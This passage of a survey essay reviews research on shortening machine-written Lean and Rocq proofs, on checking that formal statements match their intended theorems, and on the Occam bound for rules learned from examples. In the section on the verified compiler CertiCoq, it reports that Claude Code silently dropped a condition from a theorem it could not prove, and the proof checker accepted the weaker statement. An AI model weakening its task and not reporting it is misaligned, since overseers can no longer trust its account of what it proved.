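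The original proofs came from Vampire's default strategy, and the researchers have not yet tested whether other strategies would find shorter ones directly. All the problems involve proving that one equation implies another. The results show that the first proofs of such theorems are often more than twice as long as necessary, but proofs in other areas may have less to remove.

### Training a language model to shorten proofs

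Language models can write Lean proofs that run to thousands of lines. Many systems reward a model in training only for producing a valid proof, so training does not discourage redundant steps. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion parameters to shorten such proofs. They measured length in tokens, ignoring comments and the length of names.

No large collection of long proofs paired with shorter ones was available, so the researchers generated their own training data. They trained a model to turn written solutions of mathematics problems into outlines in Lean, and made each step of an outline a separate theorem. They then removed the theorems that Lean's automation could prove by itself, which left 307,000. Goedel-Prover-V2, an existing language-model prover, found proofs for 145,000 of them.

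The main version of ProofOptimizer learned from proofs it had shortened itself. In each of three rounds, the model proposed four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean checked them. The researchers kept the shortest valid version and trained the model on it if it was at least 20% shorter than the proof it replaced.

A second version used reinforcement learning after two such rounds. If the original proof has length |x| and the new one has length |y|, the reward for a valid proof that is no longer than the original is

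(|x| − |y|) / |x|.

The version trained with reinforcement learning is rewarded for the fraction of a proof's length it removes, so cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 earns 0.75. An invalid or longer proof earns nothing. With one attempt per proof, this version removed 63.6% of the length on average on the benchmark miniF2F, compared with 49.0% for the main version. With 32 attempts, it did slightly worse than the main version, 70.9% against 72.3%, because reinforcement learning had made its attempts less varied.

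Gu and colleagues achieved the largest reductions by applying the main version of the system repeatedly. The system first deletes tactics that have no effect, then samples many shorter proofs, keeps the shortest valid one and starts again from there. They tested this on Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs of problems from miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and PutnamBench, which is based on a university-level contest.

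| | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of proofs | 194 | 75 |
| Average length at the start | 334 | 1,468 |
| After deleting tactics with no effect | 302 | 1,359 |
| After one round | 144 | 1,123 |
| After six rounds | 104 | 969 |
| After eight rounds | 75 | 811 |
| Average reduction per proof | 87.9% | 57.2% |

The first six rounds used 64 samples each and the last two used 1,024. The percentages in the last row are averages over proofs, so a short proof counts as much as a long one. Measured by total length, the reductions are smaller, about 78% and 45%, because the long proofs lost a smaller share of their tokens. Long proofs have more to remove, but they are harder for the model to shorten without making them invalid.

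Repairing failed attempts to shorten a proof was less useful than making new ones. When Gu and colleagues gave invalid proofs and Lean's error messages to Goedel-Prover-V2, it fixed 62% of the ones from miniF2F. But many of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals, and fewer than 5% were shorter than the best version already found.

The researchers also tried four proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by Seed-Prover, another language-model system.

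| Problem | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction | Speed of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% | 1.02 times as fast |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% | 1.02 times as fast |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% | 1.25 times as fast |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% | 1.81 times as fast |

These proofs were too long for the model to process all at once, so it shortened the proof of each lemma separately and left all the statements unchanged. It could not merge two lemmas or replace the overall plan. Much shorter proofs may therefore exist. The shortening took about 3,000 hours of processor time per problem on high-end graphics chips.

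Shorter proofs may also be better training material. Gu and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of proofs of the same theorems, with average lengths of 147 and 85 tokens. The model trained on the shorter proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F. They describe this experiment as preliminary.

Later systems reportedly shorten proofs further. *Lean Refactor* (2026) describes one that gives a general-purpose language model, without further training, shortening strategies that worked on other proofs. It reportedly outperforms ProofOptimizer on competition problems, most clearly on PutnamBench. It calls the model 30 times per theorem, whereas ProofOptimizer drew 2,432 samples from a much smaller model, so these numbers do not show which system needs less computation.

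Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as its model, Lean Refactor shortened PutnamBench proofs by 51% on average. The coding assistant Claude Code, using the same model and basic Lean tools, shortened them by 34%. With randomly chosen strategies, Lean Refactor still shortened them by 47%, so choosing relevant strategies explains only a small part of its advantage.

*LeanPolish* (2026) describes a program that tries a fixed list of automated tactics on each part of a proof. A model then learns from the replacements that Lean accepts. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes a system for a set of 60 tasks that considers not only a proof's length but also how much computation it takes to check and whether it works in several versions of Lean. A language model proposes replacements, and a separate program keeps the best one that Lean has verified.

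### Short proofs that take longer to check

Most of the proofs that ProofOptimizer shortened also ran faster. Of the 194 miniF2F proofs, 114 became more than 10% faster and 56 more than 50% faster. For the 75 PutnamBench proofs, the numbers were 50 and 22. In one case, the original proof went through all the integers from −448 to −1. ProofOptimizer replaced the whole proof with a single call to a tactic for integer arithmetic, which cut the checking time from 2.5 seconds to 0.5.

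Halving the length of a proof does not halve the time it takes to check. The first olympiad proof lost almost 16,000 tokens and ran only 2% faster. Some shortened proofs were much slower than the originals. In an example from Gu and colleagues about an arithmetic sequence, the time rose from 0.9 seconds to 10.8. The new proof consists of two tactics, which expand long sums into very large terms.

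In another example, Lean's checking time rose from 4.9 seconds to 74.6 after ProofOptimizer shortened the proof. The theorem concerns two positive whole numbers, m and n, and both proofs reduce it to cases where m and n are at most 71. The original proof applies a quick arithmetic test to each value of m, which settles 69 of the 71, and goes through the values of n only for the other two. ProofOptimizer deleted the test because the proof is valid without it. Lean then had to examine all 71 × 71 = 5,041 pairs, compared with 142 before.

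The procedure aimed only to reduce the number of tokens, so a shortened proof could be slower than its original. Gu and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on miniF2F again, this time choosing the valid version with the fewest heartbeats, Lean's measure of computational work. None of the resulting proofs was slower than its original. The number that became more than 10% faster rose from 114 to 138, and the number more than 50% faster rose from 56 to 81. The proofs averaged 96 tokens, compared with 75 when the system minimised length, but were still far shorter than the original 334.

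Minimising either proof length or heartbeats improves both, because the two usually fall together. When they conflict, the user has to decide which matters more. Gu and colleagues suggest minimising a combination of the two but have not tested this.

### Proofs written by machines and by people

All these reductions are between one machine-written proof and another, so they do not show how machine proofs compare with those that people write in the same formal language.

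CertiCoq is a compiler whose developers prove its stages correct in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. Experts had spent several months on the proof for one stage. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to write a proof for a closely related stage, with the human proof as a template. The work took about 96 hours and needed almost no manual proof writing.

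The machine-written proof has 7,783 lines, 47% more than the human-written proof's 5,294. The whole difference comes from the main theorem, which takes 4,755 lines in the machine's version and 2,243 in the human one.

However, the two proofs are of different theorems, so the comparison is loose. The machine's theorem is harder in one respect, because the proof has to keep track of the surrounding program, and easier in another, because its stage of the compiler introduces fewer intermediate steps. Only the human proof covers programs that never finish. Paraskevopoulou concludes only that the figures suggest the model writes more verbosely. One likely cause is that it often re-proved lemmas that already existed elsewhere in the project.

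The same experiment shows why a program that rewrites proofs must not be able to change the theorem. When the model could not prove one part of a statement, it removed a condition without reporting this, and Rocq accepted the weaker version. The change was discovered only during work on the final theorem.

Machine proofs are sometimes shorter than human ones. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an early language-model prover for Lean whose proofs were shorter than those in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, more than a third of the time. The mathlib proofs were not easy to improve on, because contributors often shorten proofs themselves, a practice known as golfing.

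There is strong evidence that first proofs are far from the shortest. Three quite different methods each removed more than half the length of typical long proofs, and none of the studies showed that its final proofs were the shortest possible. The evidence that people understand the shorter proofs better is much weaker, because none of the studies tested this. Kondylidou and colleagues call their shorter proofs "arguably easier to understand by humans". *ImProver 2* (2026), which describes a model trained to improve Lean proofs by measures such as the number of tactics, states that these measures do not establish what human maintainers prefer.

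A shorter proof can be less informative, as one of ProofOptimizer's examples shows. The theorem is that abc = −56, given three linear equations in a, b and c. The original 214-token proof expresses b and c in terms of a, derives a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplies them. The shortened 11-token proof states that a = −4 and leaves the rest to Lean's automation, so a reader who wants to know b and c has to solve for them.

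## Whether shorter solutions are easier to check

People who prefer short proofs often say that they are easier to check, but checking a proof can mean three different tasks:

- making sure that each step follows from earlier ones
- making sure that the formal statement says what its author meant
- understanding why the result holds

A proof assistant can check the steps of a proof of any length, so people only have to check the statement being proved. Shortening the proof doesn't make that easier, because the statement stays the same. A shorter proof may be easier to understand, but only if shortening it didn't remove the explanation.

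### Checking that each step follows

The length of a formal proof mainly affects how long a computer takes to check it, though ProofOptimizer's shortened proofs did not always run faster than the originals. A verified program has checked a proof of 175 terabytes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth external force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and that translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote, and part of their task was to decide whether the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim.

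Many proofs have no formal version, so people still have to check their steps. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the proofs that Lean had not checked would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

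OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within about a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also corrected proofs, claims and hypotheses in 14 more manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae cites a *Scientific American* report that experts had detected a significant error before the withdrawal.

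A reader can easily overlook a wrong sign, and a longer proof gives more chances to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader's attention lapses on 1% of steps, independently. The chance of reading n steps without a lapse is then 0.99^n. The table gives this chance for proofs of 62 and 20 steps, the lengths of the original and shortened proofs in Tao's challenge.

| Steps | Lapses per step | Chance of no lapse |
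|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1% | 54% |
| 20 | 1% | 82% |
| 20 | 3% | 54% |

The shorter proof is much safer if its steps are as easy to follow as those of the longer proof. But it may be shorter only because each step combines several of the longer proof's steps. If this raises the lapse rate to 3%, the shorter proof is no longer safer.

Combining steps also makes a single error easier to miss. If a proof contains exactly one wrong step, the reader misses it only by lapsing on that step, and the chance of this is 1% in the first two rows and 3% in the last, regardless of length. Both rates are invented, and real lapses probably cluster in the hard parts of a proof. The calculation shows only that the number of steps alone does not determine how safely someone can check a proof.

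A compact proof can shift work to the reader, as a comparison of olympiad proofs shows. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs and another criticise them. The system produced proofs for five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the researchers compared these with published human solutions.

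| Problem | Human proof (words and symbols) | Model's proof | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 321 | 1,105 | The model missed a shortcut |
| 2 | 495 | 490 | The human proof is geometric and clearer; the model's is algebraic |
| 3 | 320 | 604 | Same structure, but the human proof leaves more for the reader to work out |
| 4 | 599 | 690 | Almost the same proof |
| 5 | 434 | 434 | The human proof looks neater; the model's gives more detail and is easier to follow |

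The human proof is about half as long as the model's on problem 3 because it leaves readers to fill in steps, and it is shorter on problem 1 because it uses a better idea. The lengths alone do not show which reason applies. On problem 5, the two proofs are the same length, but Le Duc and Liberti found the inferences in the model's proof easier to understand. The model's solution also proves a uniqueness claim that the human proof only states.

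These are the judgements of two researchers on five problems, and the researchers did not time readers or count readers' mistakes. The lengths are also only roughly comparable, because one set was measured on text extracted from a PDF and the other on marked-up text with formulas written as code.

### Checking that the statement says what was meant

A proof assistant establishes that a proof proves its formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the intended theorem, a valid proof can pass the check without establishing the theorem. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that automatic checking makes such errors easier to miss. A mathematician who checks a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so has a good chance of noticing something odd in the theorem's statement. Nobody makes that incidental check when a machine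 checks the proof instead.

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people still have to read in the Lean files for the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026. The files keep the statements separate from the proofs so that a reader can examine the statements without reading the proofs.

| | August 2026 files |
|---|---|
| Proofs | 20.6 MB |
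| Statements | 55.6 KB |
| Theorems stated | 38 |
| New definitions in the statements | 218 |

The proofs are 379 times as large as the statements. Because Lean checks the proofs, people have to read only the 55.6 KB of statements, and shortening the proofs would not reduce that work.

The statements are short but not easy to check. They use 218 definitions of their own, many for notions that already have a standard meaning. A reader has to compare each of those definitions with the standard meaning before judging the theorem. One statement, about the closest vector problem in computer science, has 40 new definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP. Two others have only three each. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using definitions from Lean's shared library where they exist, because many people have already examined them.

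OpenAI's files list their review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI system reviewed them. Kallel and El Louadi point out that this does not rule out a person having read the statements too. They also call the number of bytes a crude measure of reading effort, and their count gives a hard definition the same weight as an easy one.

One of the ten results, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was disputed. The conjecture concerns certain infinite groups and algebras built from them. A critic claimed that the groups in the construction lack a property the conjecture requires. Others rejected the criticism, and the question was still open four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi describe the 223-line formal statement as an afternoon's reading for the right person. But that person must be a specialist in the field who reads Lean fluently, and they estimate that a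 proper judgement would take days.

Kallel and El Louadi place the dispute in the proof, over whether the lemmas that establish the property apply to the groups actually constructed. This is difficult to reconcile with their own description of the files, in which they report that the statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. If so, and if Lean is sound, Lean would have rejected a proof that used an inapplicable lemma. That leaves a specialist to examine the statement's other definitions and whether together they express the conjecture.

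Changing the order of two phrases can make a statement wrong. The Flyspeck project produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Its lead author, Thomas Hales, bounded the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. As Kallel and El Louadi recount, a later reader noticed that c could depend on the arrangement, while the intended theorem has one c for all arrangements. "For every arrangement there is a c" is weaker than "there is one c that works for every arrangement". The two statements are almost the same length, and a proof assistant checks whichever one the user gives it.

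#### How often formal statements are wrong

Reviews of recent projects have found faulty statements even where people had already checked them or Lean had accepted the proofs. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people translated into Lean and reviewed. Two language models then audited each file for mistranslations and found them in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published paper itself had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers confirmed the findings by hand and corrected the files before releasing them. The same paper reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of mistranslations by October 2026.

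*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates whole research papers into Lean and proves their results. Four experts in mathematical optimisation compared 494 of its statements, from 20 papers, with the originals. They judged 473 faithful and the other 21, which came from seven of the papers, unfaithful. Lean had accepted all of these developments. The experts reviewed the statements only after the proofs were complete, because the system may revise a statement while trying to prove it.

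The error rates of 22% and 4% do not show that the automatic system was more reliable than the people, because the theorems came from different fields, and different reviewers looked for the mistakes.

*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to review 201 main results from the 173 manuscripts of October 2026 that had Lean projects. One manuscript claims that there is a two-dimensional object, built from points, edges and triangles, with certain properties. Its main theorem in Lean is a single line that refers to a definition called MainStatement. To find out what the theorem says, a reader has to follow that definition to others, and nothing in them requires the object to be two-dimensional. The formal theorem would therefore still be true if only higher-dimensional objects had the other properties.

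OpenAI acknowledges in its notes that the formal version omits this condition. But when Shen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra access to the whole project, it concentrated on proof details and wrongly reported that the theorem matched the manuscript. The project code for the theorem contains 4,550 declarations (named definitions, theorems and similar items) in 417 files. Only 24 of them, including the theorem itself, determine what the theorem means. Shen and colleagues wrote a program that extracts these 24 and leaves out the proofs.

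Across the 201 results, the median statement depends on 17 other declarations in its project, and the largest depends on 1,041. The number of dependencies would be a more useful measure of complexity for this task than the length of the proof. The review is preliminary because it compared most statements with descriptions in the Lean files instead of the original manuscripts, and no person has yet confirmed its judgements.

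*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tests how well language models can do such reviews. It contains 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, and 110 of the statements do not match their sources. The researchers searched the projects' histories for likely mistakes, so this proportion does not show how common mismatches are. The best of six models judged 82.7% of the cases correctly, while answering "does not match" every time would have scored 56%. GPT-6 Astra wrote the first version of the reference answers and a person reviewed only the uncertain ones, so the score partly measures agreement between models.

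Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool can take over this task. A program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, such as a second translation of the same theorem. Someone then has to decide whether the second translation is faithful, which is the same problem again. It follows that the comparison must end in a judgement rather than a proof, but not that only people can make that judgement. The audit of the 50 *Annals* theorems is evidence that models can catch errors that human reviewers missed, although people still confirmed each finding.

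### Understanding why the result holds

A person can verify every step of a proof without learning why the theorem is true. Understanding a proof usually takes more than following it. According to *Explorable Proofs* (2026), expert readers look for the overall idea and for methods they can reuse, and they test the claims on examples. Novices tend to reason in the abstract and don't try the examples that would help them.

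Two proofs from 2026 show how mathematicians can make a machine's proof understandable. In May, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, five mathematicians published a version of the proof that they called "short, digested, human-verified". Kallel and El Louadi emphasize that the mathematicians digested the argument by connecting it with ideas already known in the field, and that others could then evaluate it.

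The other proof solved Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic, produced a Lean proof in January. Two days after the announcement, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it. The simplified proof still had to be turned into a version that people could read, which the writeup's author did as a separate step with ChatGPT.

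Several mathematicians learned little from the October manuscripts. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes, in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other authors better.

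Length is one reason the manuscripts are hard to read. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, notes that some have 170 to 200 pages. Xie also mentions nested limits and many parameters, and says that finding the central idea can mean tracing dependencies across many sections. Cutting pages would not remove these difficulties unless it also simplified the argument. To help readers, Xie wrote a short entry for each of 38 groups of manuscripts, stating the claim, the main new devices and the caveats. The entries relied on readings by AI systems and do not certify the proofs, but they give a specialist somewhere to start.

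The number of results also makes them hard to check. OpenAI published a document of about 40 pages to guide readers through the collection, and the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo called even reading through the list of abstracts overwhelming, as Infobae reports. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal check. Knowing which manuscripts to read would help readers more than shortening each one.

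Machine proofs also seem to be organised differently from human ones. *Studying proof data with proof theory* compares formal proofs with versions that derive the result directly from the axioms, without lemmas. AI-written proofs achieve 31% of the shortening that lemmas make possible, compared with 73% for proofs in Lean's library mathlib. Among proofs that do not call Lean's automation, the figures are 55% and 86%.

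*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI proofs tend to rebuild results from the foundations where people would cite an established shortcut. The results that AI proofs cite also lie further back in the theory, at a mean distance of 111.2, compared with 86.3 for human proofs. According to the paper, this should make the proofs harder to read, but mathematicians who know about the pattern may find them easier to follow. Both claims are inferences from the structure of the proofs and were not tested on readers.

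### Working memory and the order of steps

A proof is harder to check when a result is used long after it is derived, because the reader has to remember it in the meantime. The order of the same steps can therefore change how much the reader has to remember, but proof length doesn't measure this because it only counts the steps.

In *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026) measure the demand with a pebbling game. They draw a proof as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that uses it. A pebble on a point means that the reader is keeping that result in mind. The rules are:

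1. The player may put a pebble on a step only if all the steps it uses have pebbles. A step that uses no others, such as an assumption, may receive a pebble at any time.
2. Each step receives a pebble only once.
3. A pebble disappears as soon as every step that uses its result has received one.
4. The game ends when the conclusion has a pebble.

The peak cost is the largest number of pebbles on the graph at once. The cumulative cost is the number of pebbles on the graph after each move, added up over the whole game. Lindsay and colleagues compare the proof to a lecture at a blackboard, where the peak cost determines how big the board must be and the cumulative cost reflects how cluttered it is throughout the talk.

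A small proof from their paper shows the difference. Its assumptions are P, Q, and "if P, then Q implies R". The first and third give "Q implies R", and adding Q gives R. Metamath, the proof assistant used in the study, stores the proof in the order on the left.

| Move | Metamath's order | Pebbles | Better order | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q | 1 | P | 1 |
| 2 | P | 2 | If P, then Q implies R | 2 |
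| 3 | If P, then Q implies R | 3 | Q implies R | 1 |
| 4 | Q implies R | 2 | Q | 2 |
| 5 | R | 1 | R | 1 |

Both versions have five steps. Metamath's order has a peak of 3 and a cumulative cost of 9. The other order postpones Q until the proof needs it, which reduces the peak to 2 and the cumulative cost to 7.

Metamath orders proof steps to suit its checker, which keeps results in a stack. Each rule takes its premises from the top of the stack in a fixed sequence. This makes the checker simple and fast, but the order is hard for people to follow. In one proof in Metamath's library, the first step introduces an assumption that no other step uses until step 48.

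Trying every possible order is impractical for larger proofs, so Lindsay and colleagues used rules of thumb. Their program works backwards from the conclusion. When a step has several premises, it puts the one with the most demanding derivation first. The reader then has to remember only that result while going through the easier derivations, instead of remembering all the easier results throughout the hard one.

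The researchers ran the program on 47,248 proofs from Metamath's main library, which is based on set theory. Of these, 29,338 use no result more than once. The table gives the average reductions for one of the best combinations of rules.

| | Peak cost | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that use each result once | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Proofs that reuse some results | 23.6% | 25.0% |

For the proof with the 48-step gap, the peak fell from 9 to 6 and the cumulative cost from 224 to 137. But among proofs that reuse results, the rules raised the cumulative cost in 4.3% of cases and the peak in 2.5%. The two measures can also conflict. One reordering lowered the cumulative cost from 31 to 27 but raised the peak from 3 to 4, and Lindsay and colleagues suggest that a brief peak may be worth it.

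None of these savings shortens the proof, so choosing proofs with fewer steps would not achieve them. But Lindsay and colleagues did not test any readers, and they present the costs only as a stand-in for mental effort. Every pebble counts the same, whether the reader has to remember P or a formula of 60 symbols. The researchers doubt that reordering would noticeably improve a proof whose cost is very high in every order. Metamath's native order is also easy to improve on, since nobody designed it for reading, and a proof that a mathematician wrote for colleagues may have less to gain.

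### Experiments with people

Karol Pąk had earlier studied the order of proof steps for the proof assistant Mizar. His guiding principle was that a proof should introduce a premise shortly before the step that uses it. In 2012, Pąk and Schubert described experiments with human subjects on how the order of steps affects readability. Lindsay and colleagues cite these experiments but don't report the results.

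Experiments on short rules and programs provide more evidence about complexity itself. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if-then rules that explained the choices of an imaginary system. The system recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so the participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each participant did one of three tasks:

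- predict what the system would recommend
- decide whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules
- decide whether the answer would change if one of the inputs changed

The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts in them and how often the same terms recurred. More complex rules slowed people down but affected their accuracy much less. New concepts had a larger effect than repeated terms, and the pattern was the same for meals and medicines and across the three tasks.

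Lage and colleagues' results matter for complexity measures that reward definitions. A new name saves repetition, but readers have to learn the concept behind it, and the results suggest that the saving may not always justify the extra learning. Readers of OpenAI's August files face a similar burden on a much larger scale, with 218 new definitions, although the rules about alien meals in Lage and colleagues' study are far simpler than research mathematics.

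In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could learn from a program that a machine had learned from examples and written as logical rules. Participants could not work out a certain relation from examples alone, but could apply it correctly after reading the machine's definition.

Rules learned by a machine can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) taught people to play simple two-player games, with or without a strategy learned by a program. They proposed that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window", where the rules are simple enough for people to learn and applying them mentally takes less effort than solving the problem without them. People who received rules inside the window did significantly better than those who learned on their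 own, while those who received rules outside it did significantly worse.

A short explanation can fail because of the second limit. A two-line strategy is useless to a player who must work through hundreds of positions to apply it. As in Levin's search, time matters as well as length, but here the relevant time is how long a person needs to apply the rules.

Being able to follow a rule is also different from noticing when it is wrong. In experiments with 3,800 participants in total, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment. Some participants could see how it calculated its prediction, while others saw only the prediction.

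People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow that output more closely, and seeing how a model worked made people worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think the additional information overloaded them. If the same holds for proofs and programs, a reader could reproduce every step of a simple candidate and still not notice that it gives the wrong answer. The experiment used a numerical model and members of the public, so expert readers of proofs may behave differently.

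Mathematicians do not seem to equate simplicity with quality. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2015) asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and to rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four main dimensions, which the researchers named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. A proof rated as beautiful was hardly more likely than any other to be rated as simple. The survey recorded opinions and did not test whether the mathematicians had understood the proofs. But it counts against the assumption, common since Hilbert's time, that the simplest proof is also the one mathematicians would most admire.

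## Whether a simple rule that fits the examples is more likely to be right

A rule that fits a set of examples may still be wrong on the next case, unlike a proof that Lean accepts, which proves its formal statement however complicated it is. Many rules usually fit the same examples but give different answers for the next case. Two arguments favour choosing the simplest one. The first, which has been proved, is that a search restricted to simple rules tries fewer candidates, so fewer wrong ones fit the examples by chance. The second assumes that the rules people look for tend to be simple, which may be true in one field and false in another.

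### Counting false passes

Suppose a search tries N wrong candidates and each one passes the check with probability q. The expected number of false passes is N·q, even if the candidates resemble one another, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

For example, suppose every rule answers yes or no, and each wrong rule has an even chance of agreeing with each example. Then q is 1/2^10, or about one in a thousand, with ten examples, and about one in a million with twenty. The last column of the table assumes that the search space also contains one right rule and that the wrong rules pass independently of one another.

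| Wrong candidates | Examples | Expected false passes | Chance that a passing candidate, picked at random, is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9.8 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 977 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.95 | 64% |

The first three rows use the same check, but a pass is strong evidence in the first row and almost none in the third. Even if users set a size limit only to save time, the smaller search makes a pass stronger evidence.

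If the limit excludes the right rule, any rule that passes is wrong. A small search space still helps in this case, because the search will probably return nothing, and the user will then know that something is wrong with the limit or the language. With ten examples, the chance that at least one wrong candidate passes is about 9% if there are 100 candidates, but a false pass is practically certain if there are a million.

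In practice, wrong rules seldom behave like coin tosses. A rule that is right in 99 cases out of 100 will pass a check with ten examples about 90% of the time. A random sample of reasonable size cannot eliminate all such rules, so the standard theorem about examples covers only rules whose error rate is above a chosen level.

### The Occam bound

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published the theorem in 1987, in a paper called "Occam's Razor". Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021), in *SYNGUAR*, restate it for programs inferred from examples. The examples must be independent random draws from the same source as the cases on which the rule will be used. A rule's error rate is the probability that it gives a wrong answer on such a case. The user chooses the highest acceptable error rate, ε, and an acceptable risk, δ, that the guarantee fails. The proof has four steps:

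1. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m. This is at most e^(−εm), where e is about 2.718.
2. If the search space contains N rules, the probability that at least one bad rule passes all m examples is below N · e^(−εm).
3. This is at most δ if m is at least (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).
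4. There are 2^k strings of k bits, so at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n rules have a description of n bits or fewer. The sum is 2^(n+1) − 1, and using 2^(n+1) for N gives the bound.

The number of examples that suffices is therefore

m = (1/ε) · ((n + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule of at most n bits that fits all m examples then has an error rate of at most ε.

For an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives 384 examples for rules of up to 20 bits and 2,879 for rules of up to 200 bits. The second set contains about 2^180 times as many rules but requires only seven and a half times as many examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules. Each further bit adds about 14 examples. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% adds only 46, while halving the acceptable error rate doubles the total.

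The bound also shows what is wrong with a lookup table. A table that stores the answers to m yes-or-no examples takes at least m bits, but at an error rate of 5% the bound requires about 14m examples for a rule of that length, so the table is always too long for the examples it was built from. A 20-bit rule that fits 384 examples is different because it is too short to store all their answers.

The bound is conservative, so fewer examples may be enough in practice. Step 2 adds up each bad rule's chance of passing as if no two ever passed together, and step 4 counts every string of bits, although many strings describe the same rule or none. The argument gives no assurance that a long rule that fits the examples is right, but it doesn't imply that such a rule is probably wrong.

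### Why any small set of rules would do

The proof depends only on the number of rules. Suppose someone picks a million rules at random, each a million symbols long, before seeing any data. The formula in step 3 then gives 369 as the number of examples needed, and a rule from this set that fits them all is as trustworthy as a short one. Simplicity matters to the proof only because there are few short strings, so short rules form a small set.

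In practice, a million rules chosen at random would almost certainly include none that fits 369 examples. People search among short rules because they expect to find a good one there. The theorem limits the risk of accepting a bad rule, but it gives no reason to expect a good rule to be short.

The set also has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. As the background section showed, any rule, however complex, can be described in one bit in some programming language. With n = 1, the formula requires 120 examples. Someone could look at 120 examples, write a lookup table for them and then design a language in which the table takes one bit. The guarantee would fail because different examples would have led to a different language, so the real search space was the set of all such tables. A researcher can easily make a milder form of this mistake by accident. Adding a convenient operation to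 the language after looking at the examples makes the rule shorter but no more reliable.

Random sampling matters just as much. If the user wants squaring but every example uses 0 or 2, the doubling rule fits them all, however many there are, and its error rate on inputs from that source is zero. It still gives the wrong answer for 3. The bound covers only cases from the same source, and even there it allows an error rate of ε. An error rate of 5%, for example, is too high if the user needs every answer to be right.

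### Reasons to expect a simple rule to be right

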